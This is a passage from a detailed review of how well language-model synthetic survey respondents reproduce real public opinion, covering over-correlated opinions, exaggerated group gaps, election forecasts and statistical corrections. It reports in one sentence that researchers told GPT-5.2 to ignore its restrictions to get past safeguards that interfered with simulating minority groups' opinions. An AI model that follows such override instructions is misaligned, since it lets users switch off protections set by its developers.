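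In the ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo experiment, the average synthetic ratings of social groups all fell within one standard deviation of the real averages. However, the synthetic ratings varied too little, and the relations between traits and ratings were often wrong.

The researchers ran 22 regressions, which estimate how ratings change with each trait when the others stay the same, and compared the coefficients from the synthetic data with those from real respondents. 48% of the coefficients differed significantly, and 32% of those, or about 15% of the total, had the opposite sign. A social scientist using the synthetic data might have concluded, for example, that warmth towards a group rises with age when it really falls. The coefficients for ideology came closest to the real ones, while the effect of party was too strong and the coefficients for non-political traits were much less accurate.

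Low variation is also a problem for people who use synthetic data only to plan a real survey. The researchers asked how many partisans a survey would need to detect that hostility between the parties had grown since 2012. For a 99% chance of success, the sample size is roughly

n = (1.96 + 2.33)² × σ² / δ²,

where δ is the size of the change and σ is the standard deviation of the answers. The real data had a change of 7.8 points and a standard deviation of 31.4, which gives about 300 people. ChatGPT's answers had a larger change (12.5) and a smaller standard deviation (16.1), and the researchers' calculation from them called for only 33. A real survey of 33 people would have had about a 70% chance of missing the change.

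### Opinions that fit together too well

Most people's political opinions are only loosely connected. Someone may favour both strict gun laws and low taxes, so knowing one view isn't enough to infer the other. Political scientists call the strength of these connections constraint, and have found it highest among people who follow politics closely.

Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions. A single underlying dimension, such as left to right, accounted for a substantially larger share of the variation in opinions among synthetic respondents than among real ones. The synthetic data also lacked the weaker patterns that connect real people's opinions. When Barrie and Cerina removed the variation that the persona's traits explained, constraint (how closely opinions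 are tied to each other) fell far more in the models than among people. Much of the excess constraint therefore arises because the models tie opinions too closely to the same few traits, which also ties the opinions to each other.

In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) found that, across three American surveys, opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated among synthetic respondents as among people. The highest figure came from GPT-6.1 Sol, the newest model in any of these comparisons. It answered all of a persona's questions in one reply, which may have made its answers more consistent. Suchecki and Florès asked every question separately but found the same pattern. In their data, real people's answers to the 15 questions varied along the equivalent of nearly ten independent dimensions,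 while both models' answers varied along about five.

Differences in the model and prompts may explain why the original silicon sampling study got a different result, with GPT-3 reproducing the associations between survey answers almost exactly on average. GPT-3 was a base model, and its prompts contained eleven of each person's real answers, which already had human levels of consistency. With only a short persona, the model has to supply the associations itself.

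### Flattened groups and wider gaps

In a well-known criticism of synthetic respondents, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found that language models "flatten" identity groups. As Shor and colleagues summarise it, this means that models fail to reproduce the variety of views within each group. Chen and colleagues present over-determination as the opposite of flattening, but the disagreement is mostly about the word, which they take to mean that differences between groups disappear.

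A model can understate the variety within groups and exaggerate the gap between them at the same time, for example if it gives nearly every Republican one set of answers and nearly every Democrat another. Bang and colleagues measured the two effects separately. The table shows their results for an online survey of 622 Americans on climate, taxes and three other issues, each as a multiple of the value among real people.

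| | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Standard deviation within parties | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Share of variation explained by party | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |

A wider gap between parties and a smaller spread within them both raise η², which is the variation between groups divided by the sum of the variation between and within them. Suppose party explains 10% of the variation among real people. A gap 2.23 times as large multiplies the variation between parties by 2.23², or about 5, which alone would raise the share from 10% to 36%. A standard deviation 0.41 times as large multiplies the variation within parties by 0.17, which alone would raise the share from 10% to 40%. Together they raise it to 77%. A high η² alone doesn't show that the parties have moved apart, so researchers should also report the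 gap and the spread within groups.

In the European data, the models also produced too much variation between people with different traits and far too little among people with the same traits. Variation that the traits did not explain made up 81% of the total among real people and, on the same scale, 26% in Gemini and 15% in GPT-5 mini.

Giving the model more information about each person helps somewhat. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, built digital twins from people's answers to 500 questions. The twins varied more than personas built from demographics alone, but less than the real people on 154 of 164 outcomes. They were also more accurate for political moderates, which is a little surprising if models mainly produce partisan stereotypes. Moderates' answers may be closer to a model's default answers. *AI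 Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) found smaller differences in accuracy by education, income and ideology when simulations drew on people's self-reports.

Bang and colleagues tried to reduce the excess correlations with a higher temperature, longer backstories and an instruction that real people often hold mixed views. In Qwen, these changes reduced the correlations mainly by making each synthetic respondent less consistent. Real Republicans disagree with each other, but each mostly gives the same answer when asked again. When real people answered the same questions ten days apart, 8.1% of their answers moved to the other side of the scale, compared with 14.9% to 18.1% of the synthetic answers between two runs with these changes.

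Bang and colleagues therefore gave each persona lasting differences from its party, such as being more liberal than fellow Republicans on taxes. Personas of people who rarely follow politics got more of these differences. The researchers assigned them at random, without using the real person's answers. In both open models, combining this method with statistical adjustments brought the correlations closer to the real ones while keeping answers consistent. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the method helped when answers were adjusted to match real toplines, but not when they were adjusted to match real results for each party.

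## Accuracy against real surveys and elections

A test of a complete synthetic survey measures the net effect of all these errors. In September 2026, Smith and five colleagues at Pew Research Center published such a test, comparing AI-generated answers with high-quality opinion polls. They concluded that synthetic surveys estimate the public mood poorly, and that the errors are especially serious for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Pew's profiles included more than demographics, so a lack of detail in the personas can't fully explain the errors.

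The test also covered timely questions, factual knowledge and differences between AI models. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), the chapter on overall accuracy, reports that synthetic respondents exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. This over-determination had already appeared in smaller experiments, and Pew found it again in a full-scale survey.

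### Verasight's tests

Verasight, the polling firm behind Morris's comparison, has tested synthetic respondents repeatedly since 2025. It sells surveys of real people, so it would lose business if clients switched to synthetic ones. Its own online panel also supplies most of the benchmarks. But it describes its methods in detail and reports results that favour synthetic surveys.

| Test | Model | Questions | Average error (points) |
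|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 poll | GPT-4o mini | Trump's approval | about 4 |
| June 2025 poll | GPT-4o mini | local zoning rules | 21 |
| December 2025 poll | GPT-5.2 | 52 on six subjects | 14.5 |
| Pooled polls, 2025–26 | GPT-5.4 | 16 on politics | 6.6 |

The first figure was the best result from several OpenAI models that Morris tested. Their average errors on Trump's approval ranged from 4 to 23 points, and the later o3 and GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o mini. A researcher without the real poll would not have known which model to use.

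The zoning question was whether to limit local zoning rules so that developers could build more homes. Among real people, 28% wanted to limit the rules, 43% wanted to keep them and 29% didn't know. The synthetic figures were 59%, 41% and 0%. Even among the real people with an opinion, only 39% wanted to limit the rules, so a housing campaign that relied on the synthetic poll would have wrongly believed it had a majority.

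Morris also included 50 real people and their answers in the prompt as examples, which raised the error on population shares from 4 to 6 points. In a second study, Verasight added step-by-step reasoning, turnout records, each person's view of Trump's tariffs and a newer model, GPT-5. Estimates of the midterm vote improved, but estimates of Trump's approval got worse, and those on immigration remained very inaccurate.

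Verasight invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions for the December 2025 poll, then put those questions to 2,000 adults and their synthetic counterparts. *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, 2026) reports an average error of 12.1 points on politics and 23.4 on health care. The personas included each person's party, ideology and 2024 vote. The researchers had to tell GPT-5.2 to ignore its restrictions, because its safeguards interfered with generating opinions for minority groups.

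The 52 questions had 305 answer options, or nearly six each, so an average error of 14.5 points per option adds up to about 85 points on a typical question. Roughly 43% of the synthetic answers, half that total, would have to change to match the real results.

Morris and Leff also found that simulated respondents tended to choose common answers too rarely and rare answers too often. They suggest that the model spreads its answers evenly when uncertain. The same pattern could arise if the model often had nearly all simulated respondents choose the same wrong answer, which would fit Pew's finding better.

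Morris and Leff left questions that allowed several answers out of the average because the synthetic respondents did so badly on them. These questions had 77 options in total, and the synthetic respondents never chose 24 of them, including four that more than 30% of real people had picked.

### The strongest version

In the most ambitious test, Morris and colleagues tried to give the method its best chance. Their system, THESEUS, works in five steps:

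1. It draws 1,000 adult citizens from Census Bureau records, with their real demographic traits.
2. It adds facts about each person's local area, such as income and the 2020 vote.
3. Statistical models fitted to about 15,000 real Verasight interviews assign each person a party, an ideology, a 2024 vote, a view of the economy and news habits.
4. GPT-5.4 estimates the probability of every answer to 16 questions.
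5. The researchers weight the results to match the population.

This goes well beyond ordinary persona prompting. Morris and colleagues put the cost of the interviews alone at $65,000 to $70,000.

| Question | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| Party preference for Congress | 1.8 |
| Trump's approval | 2.1 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Deportation policy | 9.2 |
| Voting for a third-party candidate for Congress | 10.1 |
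| Federal budget | 11.0 |
| Awareness of recent events in Venezuela | 12.8 |

The first two results are good. Real polls also have sampling error, so Morris and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of 1,000 from the real interviews and measured how far those samples were from the full results. By the usual formula, a sample of that size is off by about 1.3 points on average when the true share is 50%. THESEUS came close to this limit on the most familiar partisan questions but not on most of the others.

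Increasing the sample from 500 synthetic respondents to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Newer models, combinations of models and live news didn't help either. Having the model reason through each persona's party, ideology and past votes before answering helped most, lowering the error from roughly 8.0 to 6.7 points.

Morris and colleagues attribute 3.6 points of the 6.6-point total error to the traits assigned in the third step and the remaining 3.0 to the language model. This subtraction probably understates the model's error, because errors from separate sources partly cancel. If the two were independent, the model's share would be nearer √(6.6² − 3.6²), or 5.5 points. The weighting in the last step should also have corrected some of the error in the traits, which would make the model's share larger still.

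Real surveys can also be wrong in ways that sample size doesn't reveal. Pew Research Center notes that even some polls with randomly selected participants have been far off in recent elections because of poor weighting. CMOtech Asia reports that simulated answers from Electric Twin, a company that sells simulated audiences, fell within the same range as those of real people on most questions in a comparison of survey sources. The same comparison found that the choice of recruitment source alone could change a survey's conclusions. Falling within the human range is therefore a fairly easy test, because such large differences between human samples make the range wide.

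### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

THESEUS did best on questions that pollsters ask constantly and whose answers are easy to predict from a few political traits. Morris and colleagues say that party, ideology and past vote account for over 95% of the variation in presidential approval and party preference for Congress, so a persona that includes these traits nearly reveals the answer. Few traits predict whether someone has heard about an event in Venezuela, and that event also happened after the model's training.

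The 52-question poll helps separate the two explanations. One question asked about interest in visiting "Trump Land", a hypothetical theme park. Published polls on it are unlikely to exist, yet the average error was only 3.8 points, presumably because a person's vote predicts the answer well. The error was also small on two other questions that divide the parties, one about restricting Black Lives Matter protests (2.5 points) and one about whether capitalism works for the average American (3.4 points).

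The largest errors were on questions that people with the same traits answer differently. The error was 33 points on whether employers respect online degrees and 30 points on personal experience of inadequate medical care, though neither subject is new. Verasight's earlier study of brand awareness and product testing also found synthetic respondents much less accurate than its political studies did, which is a problem for the companies that buy them mainly for market research. The Colgate-Palmolive comparison had better results, but it used reference statements adjusted to its own surveys.

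Simulation can therefore work on a new question if party largely determines the answer, and can fail on an old one if it doesn't. Researchers may find it hard to know in advance whether it does. Someone who had never polled on zoning, for example, might have expected it to be a partisan issue.

### Why the topline can be right when the groups are wrong

The error in a topline is the weighted sum of the errors in its groups:

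topline error = Σ w_g (s_g − h_g),

where w_g is group g's share of the population, and s_g and h_g are the synthetic and real percentages in that group. Positive and negative errors cancel.

Suppose 85% of Republicans and 5% of Democrats approve of a president, and the parties are the same size. A model that estimates 75% and 15% is off by 10 points in each party, but its overall estimate of 45% is exactly right because the two errors cancel. They don't fully cancel when the parties differ in size. In a state where Republicans outnumber Democrats 60 to 40, real approval is 53% and the model's estimate is 51%. A method that matches the national result can therefore be wrong for a state or for a company's customers.

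THESEUS had an average error of 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, but 6.6 for the whole sample. Roughly half of the error therefore cancelled out when the groups were combined, as it did with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

THESEUS made the parties too similar, whereas Pew and most of the smaller experiments found exaggerated differences. Morris and colleagues report that it pulled both parties towards an even split. Asking for probabilities may have made the answers less extreme, but Chen and colleagues found exaggeration with that format too. The third step may also be a cause, because it used a separate statistical model for each political trait. If those models assigned party and past vote independently, some synthetic Republicans would have voted for Kamala Harris, and these contradictory personas would bring the parties' answers closer together.

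### Published polls in the training data

Language models are trained on news reports, which often cite polls. If the training data repeatedly includes reports that nearly all Republicans approve of a president and nearly all Democrats disapprove, a model can reproduce the published figure for the party named in the persona, and correct weights then produce an accurate topline. Articles seldom report what older Hispanic independents think, so the model has to estimate their answers without a published figure. This would produce good toplines on familiar questions, poor results in small groups and failures on new topics, much as Verasight found.

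A test on past results can't separate this kind of memory from an ability to predict opinion. Morris cites a study by Yu and colleagues in which a language model reproduced the 2020 presidential results by state with a correlation above 0.9 and picked the right winner. But they ran it during the 2024 campaign, when the 2020 results had been public for years. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) raises the same doubt about some of the best results for digital twins, because the surveys and experiments in those tests may overlap with the models' training data.

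Overlap between a survey and a model's training data doesn't prove that the model copied the answers. The Trump Land result is hard to explain by memory of a published poll, though the model may have used what it had read about Trump's supporters in general. New questions are also harder to predict because many people haven't settled on an opinion, so a drop in accuracy on new topics is consistent with memorisation but doesn't establish it.

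In an optional version of Verasight's THESEUS, a model first researched the question and estimated the national result. The researchers then shifted every synthetic respondent's probabilities so that the total moved halfway towards that estimate. This improved accuracy, especially on recent events. But the model's research might turn up a published poll, in which case the synthetic survey would add little to what the client could have looked up.

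### The 2026 midterm elections

An upcoming election is a much fairer test than a past one, because its result can't be in a model's training data. In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, Morris, Leff and Enns forecast 14 competitive Senate races with GPT-6 Sol. They drew 1,000 personas per state from a detailed population breakdown that they had adjusted to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification. They froze the forecasts five weeks before the vote and compared them with polling averages from the same day.

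| | Synthetic survey | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error in the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean | 5.7 points too Republican | 3.8 points too Republican |
| Correct winners | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared error, so large misses count more. The results come from preliminary returns of November 5.

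The polls were slightly more accurate than the synthetic survey. The two methods differed by only one race in the number of winners they called correctly, and 14 races are too few to show how they compare in general. Much of the gap in accuracy comes from the average lean. The mean squared error is the squared lean plus the squared spread of the errors around it, so the spread is √(8.3² − 5.7²), or 6.0 points, for the synthetic survey and √(6.4² − 3.8²), or 5.1 points, for the polls. Both methods also missed any changes in the last five weeks of the campaign.

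The synthetic respondents' forecast came within two points of the polls' accuracy, but the personas already contained a good deal of real data about each state, including how it voted in 2024. The comparison with polls doesn't show how much GPT-6 Sol added to that data. The forecast was also less accurate than the polls, even though Morris, Leff and Enns regard elections as arguably the best case for the method.

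Synthetic results for groups of voters had a correlation of 0.79 with the CNN Voter Poll, a survey of real voters. The synthetic respondents generally got the direction of differences right but made them too small. The largest errors were for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. Past votes and party are least useful for predicting these people's choices, as was also true of the independents whose votes GPT-3 could barely predict in the original silicon sampling study.

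In *Polling Without People*, political scientists Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) took a different approach to the House elections, giving their personas biographies, memories of important events and, in some cases, news to read. The personas then worked through the stages people are thought to go through when answering a survey question. The researchers calculated national and district results with a statistical model that estimates how each type of person votes and weights the types by their numbers in each place.

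These personas gave the Democrats a lead of 18.7 points, 10 points more than the 8.7 in the polling average. A version with demographics alone was less favourable to the Democrats. Jonaitis and colleagues see the enrichment as a step in the right direction because polls also showed a Democratic lead. The polls could have been wrong too, but even if they had understated the Democrats' lead by 3.8 points, as the Senate averages did, the synthetic lead would still have been about 6 points too large.

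In the same election year, the Senate forecasts were too Republican and the House estimate was apparently too Democratic. A pollster can't fix this by subtracting a standard amount for a model's left-wing leaning, because the error depends on the whole set-up and its direction is clear only after real people have voted or answered a poll.

### Predicting individuals

A simulated survey can be useful without predicting any one person's answers correctly, as long as its errors cancel out. Individual accuracy matters when a researcher wants to study small groups or relations between answers, or when a company claims that its synthetic customers represent particular people. The percentage of correct answers means little by itself, because if 60% of people choose the same option, always guessing that option is right 60% of the time.

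Chen and colleagues therefore compared the models with a demographic lookup table. They split the real respondents into two halves and built the table from the first half by recording the most common answer for each combination of traits, using broader groups where too few people matched. They then used the table to predict the second half's answers.

| Exact matches | General Social Survey, single answer | General Social Survey, distribution | World Values Survey, single answer | World Values Survey, distribution |
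|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7% | 58.3% | 17.0% | 26.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 58.9% | 23.6% | 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.6% | 50.9% | 17.9% | 18.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56.9% | 58.2% | 24.9% | 26.7% |
| Lookup table | 58.9% | 58.9% | 38.8% | 38.8% |

For distribution prompts, the most probable option counts as the model's answer. The score reported in the table was up to 1.6 points higher where invalid replies reduced the sample.

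In this test, no model beat the table on the General Social Survey, although Sonnet tied with it. A logistic regression using the same traits as the personas did beat it, scoring 62.2%. On the World Values Survey, every model scored 11 to 22 points below the table.

Chen and colleagues conclude that synthetic respondents add nothing to what demographics already reveal about an individual. This is a little harsh, because the demographic table used for comparison was built from thousands of real answers to the same questions, while the models received none in the prompt. No such table exists for a new question. Matching the table on the American survey is a respectable result, unless the models' training data included that survey's findings.

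The failure on the World Values Survey is also smaller than the percentages suggest, because the survey's long scales make exact matches harder. Sonnet's single answers were off by an average of 1.84 scale points, and the table's by 1.74. The models were still worse, but much of their difficulty was in matching answers exactly. The table also had an advantage, since it contained the most common answer in each of 63 countries.

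*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether models can predict people's views on one subject from their views on others. It used a telephone survey of 1,206 people after Taiwan's 2024 elections. Each prompt contained a person's demographic traits and 28 of their real answers, and the model had to predict 14 more.

| Method | Exact matches |
|---|---|
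| Most common answer every time | 46.6% |
| Logistic regression on demographics | 47.0% |
| Gemma3 27B | 47.6% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% |
| Random forest on demographics and the 28 answers | 58.3% |

The 28 answers made prediction possible. Predictions from demographics alone beat always choosing the most common answer by only 0.4 points. This is discouraging for ordinary personas, because even a method trained on this population gained almost nothing from demographics.

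Qwen was 5.5 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common answer, while the random forest was 11.7 points more accurate, so Qwen achieved a little under half of the random forest's gain from the same information. Ku and colleagues emphasise that Qwen reached about 90% of the random forest's accuracy without training on anyone's answers, but most of that accuracy required no knowledge of the individual, and the prompt included the share of the population that gave each answer.

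Accuracy also varied greatly by subject. The models averaged 67.2% on which party would best improve welfare, slightly better than the random forest. On whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification with China, they averaged 23.3%, compared with 56.1% for the random forest. That question had an 11-point scale, but so did others with much smaller gaps. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training made the models hedge on a sensitive subject. Hedging should have bunched the answers in the middle, but two of the three models gave more widely spread answers than real people did.

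On most questions, the answers from both the language models and the random forest varied too little. Any method that always predicts the most likely answer will lose some variety, so this problem isn't unique to language models. On average, the standard deviation of Qwen's answers was 84% of the real one, compared with 72% for the random forest.

Digital twins with far more information have scored better. In the Twin-2K-500 data set, which contains over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions, twins predicted held-out answers with 72% accuracy. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* reports a relative accuracy of 88%, which is 72% divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers (about 82%). Ku and colleagues cite a similar figure of 85% for Park and colleagues' interview-based twins.

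Relative accuracy adjusts for people's inconsistency, but it gives full credit for answers that almost everyone chooses. In the Taiwanese survey, guessing the most common answer would have scored 57% on this scale if people there repeated their answers 82% of the time. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports a less favourable result from a newer study, in which digital twins did not yet replicate the views of the individuals they were modelled on.

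## Checks and statistical corrections

The remedies for these errors differ mainly in how much human data they need. Some checks need none, but the most reliable correction requires new interviews on the exact question the researcher wants to simulate.

### Checks without human data

Rerunning a simulated survey with the options reversed or the persona reworded reveals unstable answers without a benchmark. Another simple check is whether all the synthetic answers could come from one population. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) formalizes this check as a test.

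Suppose a model rates how harmful a claim is on a six-point scale. Answering as men, it gives an average rating of 2, and answering as women, an average of 4. If it then gives 5 as the average opinion of the whole population, at least one of the three numbers must be wrong, because

μ(average) = q × μ(men) + (1 − q) × μ(women),

where q is the share of men and has to lie between 0 and 1. The weak version of the test lets q vary and asks whether the average falls between the two groups on a set share of the claims, such as 80%. The strong version requires a single q to fit every claim on a topic, since the mix of men and women in a population doesn't change from one claim to the next.

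Neumann and colleagues wrote 160 claims that fact-checkers might face and had models rate how much each claim could harm particular groups. They report consistency results for 96 combinations of six models, four divisive topics and four ways of asking for the average opinion. Only 12 combinations passed the weak test at the 80% level, and 19 passed the strong one.

Both versions are unreliable when a model shows almost no gap between men and women. The range between the groups is then so narrow that random variation can push the average outside it, so the weak test can fail a model that may be coherent. The strong test can become too easy to pass. Amazon's Titan passed it on two topics with any q from 0 to 1, so the test could not distinguish an all-male population from an all-female one.

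Another check compares simulated answers with patterns researchers can safely expect. For example, men and women should give the same rating to "A circle is round" and different ratings to claims about abortion. The table shows the gap between women's and men's simulated ratings for five of the nine models.

| Model | Abortion (gap expected) | Obvious facts (no gap expected) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 | 2.37 | 0.72 |
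| Mistral Large | 0.53 (not significant) | 0.03 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.10 | 0.11 |

None of the nine models met both expectations. Seven had a statistically significant gap on obvious facts, and the other two, GPT-4 and Mistral, had no significant gap on abortion. Some of these failures would hardly matter in practice. GPT-4.1, for example, failed because of a gap of 0.12 points on a six-point scale.

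Neumann and colleagues also collected about 1,600 human ratings. The GPT-3.5 models exaggerated gender gaps on uncontroversial subjects such as entertainment, while the newer models understated them on divisive subjects. GPT-5 mini, for example, understated the gap on abortion by 1.9 points. A model that exaggerates differences between parties may therefore understate those between men and women.

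Checks that compare group averages with the patterns a researcher expects miss any error that all groups share. If a model overstates support for a policy by 20 points among both men and women, the gap between them is still right and the overall average still lies between the two, so the model passes even though its overall estimate is 20 points too high. These checks also can't detect too little variety within a group or false relationships between answers to different questions, and they will pass a stereotype that the researcher shares with the model. A researcher has good reason to stop before paying for human data if the model fails, but passing is only weak evidence that its answers are right.

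### More information about each person

In 2024, Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans to build digital twins of them. They have since rerun the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5 and report the results in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked with each person for about two hours, and the researchers put the transcript in the prompt. The simulations then answered 150 core questions from the General Social Survey. The researchers removed questions that overlapped substantially with the interview.

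| Basis of the prediction | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Short self-description | 59.7% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic personas beat guessing the most common answer by only 1.1 points, even with a far more capable model than most studies of silicon samples have used. That gain closed about 5% of the gap between guessing the most common answer and people's own consistency, while the interview and survey answers together closed 67%. Missing information about the person therefore seems to limit demographic personas more than the model's ability does.

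The richer prompts also reduced most of the distortions. The average correlation between pairs of answers was 0.36 with demographic personas, 0.21 with interviews and survey answers, and 0.12 among the real people. The spread of answers rose from 70% to 87% of the human level. Simulated reactions in five psychology experiments fell from 8.2 to 4.9 times the real size. The extra information did not help in economic games played for money.

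Interviews cost money, and saving money is the main reason for simulating people. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60, or about $63,000 in all, so the approach makes sense mainly for researchers who will ask the same simulated people many later questions. A shorter interview might work nearly as well, since accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript.

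Other tests of rich personas were less encouraging. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng and colleagues tested digital twins on 19 new studies. On a measure that gives credit for near misses, the twins scored 74.8%, demographic personas 74.6% and random answers 62.9%. The correlation between twins and people was 0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographic personas. The two teams used different models and measures, but the difference in their questions may matter more. Many of the General Social Survey items resemble the material in Park and colleagues' prompts, while Peng and colleagues covered topics as varied as luxury shopping and attitudes to hiring algorithms.

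The gain from personal histories also depends on how hard a question is. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), which used a German household survey, full histories raised accuracy by 8.6 points on questions that a model without a persona answered badly, and by 2.2 points on easy ones. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia and Sharma, 2026) built personas from years of answers to a Dutch panel. These personas brought the answer distributions closer to the real ones, especially on stable attributes and values, but did not reproduce how people's answers to different questions were related.

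The latent-predisposition personas that Bang and colleagues published in November 2026, with their lasting departures from the party line, address that last problem without interviews. The full method has four steps:

1. Each persona gets a random level of interest in politics (25% high, 35% medium and 40% low) and random priorities among six values, such as tradition and security.
2. The level of interest determines how often a persona departs from the party line. Personas with high interest never do, while those with low interest do so on about four issues in five.
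3. A calculation equivalent to a sampling temperature of 0.15 makes each persona answer consistently. It turns a 60/40 split into about 94/6.
4. A final adjustment shifts the answers until the totals match real toplines or real results for each party.

Random answers also weaken correlations, so methods should be compared at the same level of consistency in their personas' answers. At 90% of human consistency, the method's distance between simulated and real correlations in the first survey was 1.65 with Qwen, compared with 2.15 for the best alternative and 1.10 between two groups of real respondents. The method had the smallest error in all six combinations of model and survey, and closed 18% to 66% of the gap between the best alternative's error and the human level. Giving the personas hobbies and daily routines instead resulted in an error of 2.10, so longer descriptions alone don't explain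 the improvement.

However, the last step needs real results for the same questions, so the method can't estimate support for a new policy. It is more useful for studying how opinions combine or how people react to messages, but even then it only reduces the errors. The method lowered Qwen's simulated reactions to news stories from 0.64 standard deviations to between 0.39 and 0.48, but the real figure was 0.10.

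A researcher who already has real answers to the questions may not need a language model. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) tested whether synthetic respondents resemble real ones across whole sets of answers. Every model did worse than a Gaussian copula, a standard statistical method that generates artificial respondents from the real percentages for each answer and the correlations between questions.

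### Models trained on survey answers

Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, training it further on some participants' survey answers, and tested it on other participants. With interviews and survey answers in the prompt, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%, the best result in their study. With only demographics in the prompt, the fine-tuned model reached 62.2%, so training did not make up for missing information about the person.

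That model had learned from other people's answers to the same questions used in the test. Results are much weaker when the question is new. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026) had four small models estimate three averages: how many calories Americans eat a day, how they compare their standard of living with their parents', and how they rate the Supreme Court's political neutrality. The table shows the error as a percentage of the true average.

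| Method | Calories | Standard of living | Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic personas, no training | 88% | 48% | 31% |
| Fine-tuning on earlier waves of the same survey | 7% | 34% | 63% |
| Fine-tuning on 3,229 questions from Pew's panel | 181% | 45% | 33% |

Fine-tuning worked well on the calorie question, which was also in the earlier wave. But reusing people's previous answers, without a model, gave nearly the same error (7.6%). The opinion questions were new, and training on earlier waves doubled the error on one of them. Training on Pew's opinion questions also doubled the error on the calorie question.

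*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) found a similar limit. On unseen questions from the types of survey its model was trained on, the model's error was 12% lower than a statistical model's. On questions from outside its training, two commercial models did better with prompts alone, with total variation distances of 0.037 and 0.033, compared with 0.047 for the trained model.

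Fine-tuning can also move an error from one group to another. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, trained the Polish model Bielik on the five personas it had simulated worst, out of 63 from three countries. All five improved and the average error fell by 16.8%. The worst-simulated personas had been Americans, but after the training they were elderly Chinese people, with none of the original five among them. When Neumann and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on human ratings of 40 claims, it met all their expectations about gender gaps, but its score on the weak consistency test fell from 44% to 19%. A team that fine-tunes a model therefore has to retest every group and rerun every check, including those the model passed before.

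### Correcting an estimate with a small human sample

Prediction-powered inference corrects the final estimate without changing the model. The researcher measures the model's error on a small group of real people and subtracts it from the result for the whole silicon sample.

Suppose 62% of 10,000 personas support a policy. The researcher also interviews 500 randomly chosen people and builds a persona for each of them with the same prompt. Among these 500 pairs, 61% of the personas support the policy but only 49% of the people do. The personas overstate support by 12 points, so the corrected estimate is

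62% + (49% − 61%) = 50%.

The correction works the same way whether the 12 points come from the model's political leaning, the order of the options or a stereotype. However, the 500 people must represent the same population as the personas, and the model must not have been trained on their answers. A model that had learned those answers would be more accurate for the 500 than for everyone else, so the correction would be too small.

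The corrected estimate is right on average, but it can be less precise than the interviews alone. Let y be a person's answer and ŷ the persona's, with support coded as 1 and opposition as 0. With N personas and n separate interviews, the variance of the corrected estimate is

Var(ŷ)/N + Var(y − ŷ)/n.

The difference y − ŷ is 0 when person and persona agree, and 1 or −1 when they don't. Its mean is −0.12. If they disagree in 30% of cases, its average square is 0.30, so its variance is 0.30 − 0.12², or about 0.286. The variance of the human answers alone is 0.49 × 0.51, or about 0.250. The correction therefore adds noise, and the researcher would have done better to ignore the personas and report 49%. Generating a million personas would not help, because N affects only the first term, which is already tiny.

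The solution is to give the synthetic part a weight, λ, between 0 and 1:

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ λŷᵢ + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − λŷⱼ).

The first sum runs over the personas and the second over the people interviewed. At λ = 0 the formula gives the human average, and at λ = 1 it gives the full correction. The variance is smallest at

λ = Cov(y, ŷ) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(ŷ)].

In the example, Var(ŷ) is 0.61 × 0.39 = 0.238 and the covariance is (0.250 + 0.238 − 0.286)/2 = 0.101, so the best weight is about 0.40.

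| Estimate | Support | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 interviews alone (λ = 0) | 49.0% | 2.2 points |
| Full correction (λ = 1) | 50.0% | 2.4 points |
| Weighted correction (λ = 0.40) | 49.4% | 2.0 points |

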